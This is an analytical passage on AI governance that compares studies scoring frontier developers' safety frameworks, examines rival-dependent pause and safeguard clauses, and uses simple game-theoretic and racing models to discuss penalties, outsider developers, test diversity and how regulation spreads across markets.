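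*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Two researchers divided the criteria between them and scored each framework from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, and two others checked the results. A phrase such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%.

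The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries that have had decades to develop their practices. A fairer target might be 54%, which is what a company would score if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on every criterion. For example, suppose one company scores 90% on audits and 10% on thresholds, while another scores 10% on audits and 50% on thresholds. They average 50% and 30%, but a company that copied the first's audits and the second's thresholds would average 70%.

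That 54% is triple the median, so developers could improve a lot by adopting each other's practices. The gap is widest for governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them. The best governance practices combined would score 75%, compared with a median of 20%. For example, Anthropic describes a role similar to an executive risk officer in detail, while most of the others don't mention one. Copying would help less with risk analysis, where even the best practices combined would score only 39%.

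The study measures only what developers promise. A developer could score well for having a capability threshold even if it set the threshold far too high. (The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.) A company can also break a promise that earned it points. xAI had committed in its framework to share test results, but it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document that reports them. xAI's draft framework had included specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework came out a month after the model and omitted the thresholds.

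*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang and colleagues, scored sixteen companies on what they had disclosed about meeting eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was just over half. On the commitment to protect model weights, eleven companies scored 0%, including Meta, Nvidia, Apple and IBM. These companies may have protected their weights, but outsiders had no evidence of it. Wang and colleagues blame part of the problem on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the commitments or inform the public about them. Some of the wording was vague, and some commitments didn't suit every company's business.

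The Future of Life Institute's grades combine evidence on the wording of safety frameworks, on disclosure, and on the tests that companies actually ran. Seven experts graded the nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, benchmark results and a survey. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

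| Study | Companies | What it mainly measures | Highest result | Typical result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 | Promises | 34% | Median of 18% |
| Wang and colleagues | 16 | Disclosure | 83% | Average just over 50% |
| Future of Life Institute | 9 | A mixture, including some conduct | C+ | Median of D- |

A company's rating can vary considerably depending on what a study measures. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework is more explicit. The Future of Life Institute, which also considered what the companies do, put Google DeepMind well ahead. The institute's experts chose their own weights and their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much they disagreed. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places, perhaps because more careful companies are more willing to answer,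 but answering also earned credit in itself.

Signing the Code was a poor predictor of a company's grade. Mistral had signed it and xAI had signed the safety chapter, but both scored below Alibaba and Z.ai, which hadn't signed any of it. The differences were small, and the Institute says the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. The Commission also had no power to enforce the rules until August, after the Institute had finished collecting evidence.

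None of the studies shows how much of the poor performance is due to fragmentation, because there is no comparison group of developers working under a common standard. The argument that fragmentation reduces compliance therefore rests mainly on developers' incentives and on what they say they will do if a rival is less careful.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's framework has provided that the company "may adjust" its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards (OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, 2025, as quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements*, 2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risk had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards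 "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. The rewrite of the framework that OpenAI announced in August 2026 could change these conditions.

Anthropic's policy used to contain a similar clause and a promise to pause if the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. That month, Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, and found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally.

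OpenAI's condition depends on what a rival has released, which outsiders can often check. Anthropic's depends on how far ahead the company is, which is much harder to check and may change from month to month. A developer could also lack a significant lead most of the time, in which case the promise to pause would rarely apply.

One reasonable argument for such clauses is that if a rival's equally capable model already helps anyone who asks, a developer that withholds its model loses customers and prevents little harm. But this argument is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, and the clauses can lead several developers to weaken their safeguards in turn. Suppose two developers each block 95% of dangerous requests, and a third releases a model that blocks 40%. The first could lower its rate to 70% and still block more than the third. The second could then go down to 60%. If a fourth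 developer compared itself only with these three, 60% might look like good practice.

Promising to follow a standard only as long as rivals do can also encourage compliance. A developer that expects its rivals to cut corners if it does has less to gain from doing so, because its advantage won't last. This only works on a developer that values the current arrangement, since one that never intended to comply loses nothing when others stop complying.

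Recent calls for a pause have the same problem in a more extreme form. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Demis Hassabis has said he would support it. But according to the Future of Life Institute, each proposal would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, all stopped together on terms that others could verify. No company has promised to go first, and the proposals don't specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

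### Choosing the easiest rules

When several schemes exist, a developer can choose the least demanding. Mark Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). But *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that he drafted the White House Accord after pitching it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping. The Accord suits his position because each signatory sets its own controls and hires its own auditor. Meta can now say it belongs to a national safety agreement, and few customers will distinguish that agreement from a stricter one.

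Letting developers choose among assessments also weakens testing. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one of three independent assessments. If it must pass all three, its chance is 0.3³, or about 3%. If its developer can try all three and publish only the best result, the chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. But requiring all three would block more safe models, because one that each assessor wrongly fails 10% of the time would pass all three only 73% of the time. Requiring developers to publish every result would be a sensible compromise, although readers would still have trouble comparing results from different tests.

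Developers may have to repeat the same work to comply with different sets of rules. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May that explains how its practices fit both California's law and the EU Code, while keeping its Preparedness Framework as the foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A large company can manage this paperwork, but repeated testing is more expensive. Suppose three regulators each require ten staff-weeks of tests, and six of those weeks cover tests that all three require. A developer would need 30 staff-weeks to satisfy them separately, but 18 if the regulators accepted one another's results for the shared tests.

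Smaller developers may not be able to find out what the rules are, which would prevent them from deliberately complying. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that smaller labs were unhappy about the secrecy of the federal testing framework.

### A race between two developers

A game like the earlier one about four weeks of safety tests can show which penalties would make developers comply. Suppose two developers each decide whether to follow a standard. If both comply, each earns 8. If only one complies, it earns 3 and the other earns 10. If neither complies, each earns 4. The table gives one developer's earnings with and without two kinds of penalty.

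| Developer's choice | Rival complies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 8 | 3 |
| Skip, no penalty | 10 | 4 |
| Skip, penalty of 3 on every skipper | 7 | 1 |
| Skip, penalty of 3 only if the rival complies | 7 | 4 |

Without a penalty, each developer does better by skipping whatever the rival does, so both skip and earn 4 each instead of the 8 they would earn if both complied. A penalty of 3 for skipping reverses this, because complying then earns 8 instead of 7 if the rival complies, and 3 instead of 1 if the rival skips. Any penalty above 2 would be enough. Neither developer has to trust the other, but both have to believe that someone will catch and punish a breach.

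The other penalty is more like pressure from customers, who can leave a careless developer for a careful one only if a careful one exists. A developer does better to comply if its rival complies (8 against 7) and to skip if its rival skips (4 against 3). It is therefore stable for both to comply or for both to skip, and developers that start out skipping could get stuck doing so.

Each developer's choice then depends on *q*, the probability it assigns to its rival complying. Complying earns 8q + 3(1 − q) on average, or 3 + 5q, and skipping earns 7q + 4(1 − q), or 4 + 3q, so complying is better when *q* is above one half. Independent testers could therefore improve compliance without fines by convincing each developer that the other will probably comply.

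*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to part of this game: trust (*q*), a larger reward when both comply (the 8), a smaller loss from complying alone (the 3), a smaller advantage from skipping alone (the 10) and a worse outcome when both skip (the 4). Standards are usually meant to reduce the advantage from skipping alone, but some of the other numbers may be easier to change. For example, if a government let compliant developers bid for its contracts, a company that complied alone would lose less.

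*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a more detailed model in which teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI won't cause a disaster if the team wins. Extra safety slows the team down by the same amount. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between the teams.

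Suppose the teams know each other's abilities, the leader is ahead by *d*, and it chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the follower has to reduce its own safety below s − d, so it can expect to earn at most s − d. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. The follower will hold back if (1 − e)s is at least s − d, which simplifies to:

s ≤ d / e

With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without falling behind, which means a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that maximum to 0.6. This somewhat supports Anthropic's view that a developer needs a lead before it can reasonably pause, but it also shows why companies in a close race can't rely on that condition for safety.

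In the model, more teams and more enmity between them can also increase the danger. So can information about rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is only slightly behind has more reason to take risks. This is a problem for proposals to publish comparable capability scores, such as perplexity. Information about whether rivals are complying can instead build the trust that the simpler game requires. The model exaggerates the pressure on developers that can keep selling their products after a rival pulls ahead, because it assumes that one team wins everything.

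### A developer outside the scheme

Now suppose a third developer enters the market from a country that hasn't joined the scheme. It skips the tests and pays no penalty. It takes customers worth 3 units from each developer that complies, but none from those that skip the tests, because they keep up with it.

| Developer's choice | Rival complies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | 5 | 0 |
| Skip, penalty of 3 on every skipper inside the scheme | 7 | 1 |

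Skipping is now better again, whatever the rival does. To prevent skipping, the penalty would have to be above 5 instead of 2. In general, it has to exceed 2 plus whatever a compliant developer loses to the outsider. If the outsider were far behind and took only half a unit, the original penalty of 3 would still work. A scheme may therefore work without weak developers, but it probably needs much stronger enforcement if it leaves out a close competitor.

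A voluntary body can't ensure compliance simply by raising its penalties, because a member facing a penalty larger than the value of membership can leave. The remaining members then have another outsider to worry about. Laws work better because a developer can't resign from them, and a government can apply them to foreign companies that sell in its market. Even so, a country can't easily recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

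How much a developer outside a safety scheme matters also depends on the type of harm. Suppose nine equally capable developers each run agents that have a 1% chance a year of causing a serious accident. If five of them join a scheme that removes this risk, the expected number of accidents falls from 0.09 a year to 0.04, so partial membership is well worthwhile. But someone who wants help with a biological weapon can try all nine models, so the five members' safeguards won't stop him if one of the other four models provides that help. For deliberate misuse, the least careful developer with a capable enough model may largely determine the risk.

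### The case for variety

The strongest reason to keep different approaches is that nobody yet knows which works best. In the study by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic scored highest on governance and on treating risks, while OpenAI scored highest on identifying and analysing them. Meta did best on describing how a disaster might happen. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four main risk areas the study looked for. If everyone had adopted one company's framework in 2023, the others might never have developed their better ideas. The 54% score was possible only because the companies tried different things.

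Companies are also free to drop parts of a framework. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI's April 2025 update stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Disagreement about which risks to include is useful if someone later finds out who was right, but that requires developers to publish their reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies don't explain why they leave a risk out.

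Variety in safety tests can also prevent one mistake from affecting every developer. Suppose any test has a 20% chance of missing a certain danger. If three developers use the same test, the chance that all three miss the danger is 20%. If they use three tests whose failures are independent, that chance falls to 0.2³, or 0.8%.

But there is also a 49% chance that at least one of the three tests misses it (1 − 0.8³), and one dangerous model may be enough to do the damage. Variety therefore helps most when a developer that finds a danger tells the others quickly. Without that sharing, three separate tests could leave the public worse off than one shared test. It would make sense for every developer to run a common set of tests, add some of its own and share the findings from those. The common set would make results comparable, and the additional tests would give developers a chance to catch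 mistakes in the common set.

The remaining argument for having several schemes is that a few large companies can try to control a single rule-setting body. Critics have already accused the planned industry authority's founders of forming a cartel. With several schemes, a smaller developer that objects to one can point to another. This protection is fairly weak at the moment, because the largest American developers helped create most of the schemes, and smaller companies can't see the federal testing framework at all.

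### Does good practice spread?

Fragmentation would do less harm if developers copied one another's best practices, since a common standard could then emerge without anyone imposing it. Safety frameworks are the best example of such copying so far. Twelve companies had a framework little more than two years after Anthropic published the first, but they copied the idea much more than the details. The frameworks leave out a lot, with a median score of 18%, and they still define thresholds differently. Weaker commitments have spread too, with four leading developers weakening their pledges to pause.

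Outside evaluation spread faster. On the day Dario Amodei promised evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman made the same promise, calling it "a great idea" in a post quoted by ETV Bharat, but the access OpenAI later gave was considerably narrower. Matching a promise is much easier than letting outsiders read sensitive records, so a matching promise is much better evidence of a shared aim than of a shared standard.

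A strict government's rules can sometimes change products sold outside its borders. The European Union required new phones to have USB-C charging ports from the end of 2024. Apple switched the iPhone to USB-C in 2023 and sold the new design worldwide, including in countries with no such law, because making a different phone for Europe would have been expensive.

Companies can vary software by country much more cheaply than physical products. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new image-capable model from the European Union, citing regulatory uncertainty. It released the model unchanged in other markets. A strict rule can therefore push a product out of one market without making it safer elsewhere.

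AI safety rules probably fall between the two cases. Training a model is so expensive that a developer is unlikely to train a separate one for each jurisdiction, and a test done for European regulators covers the same model in Brazil. Rules about training, testing and protecting the weights should therefore spread fairly well beyond Europe, as long as the developer wants to sell there. Rules about misuse filters are less likely to spread, because a developer can turn a filter on for French users and off for everyone else.

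As American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute. Meta did so despite refusing to sign the EU Code. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who could stop a release.

A developer's home government can act more directly. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. The US government does not have this power over a model trained in Hangzhou.
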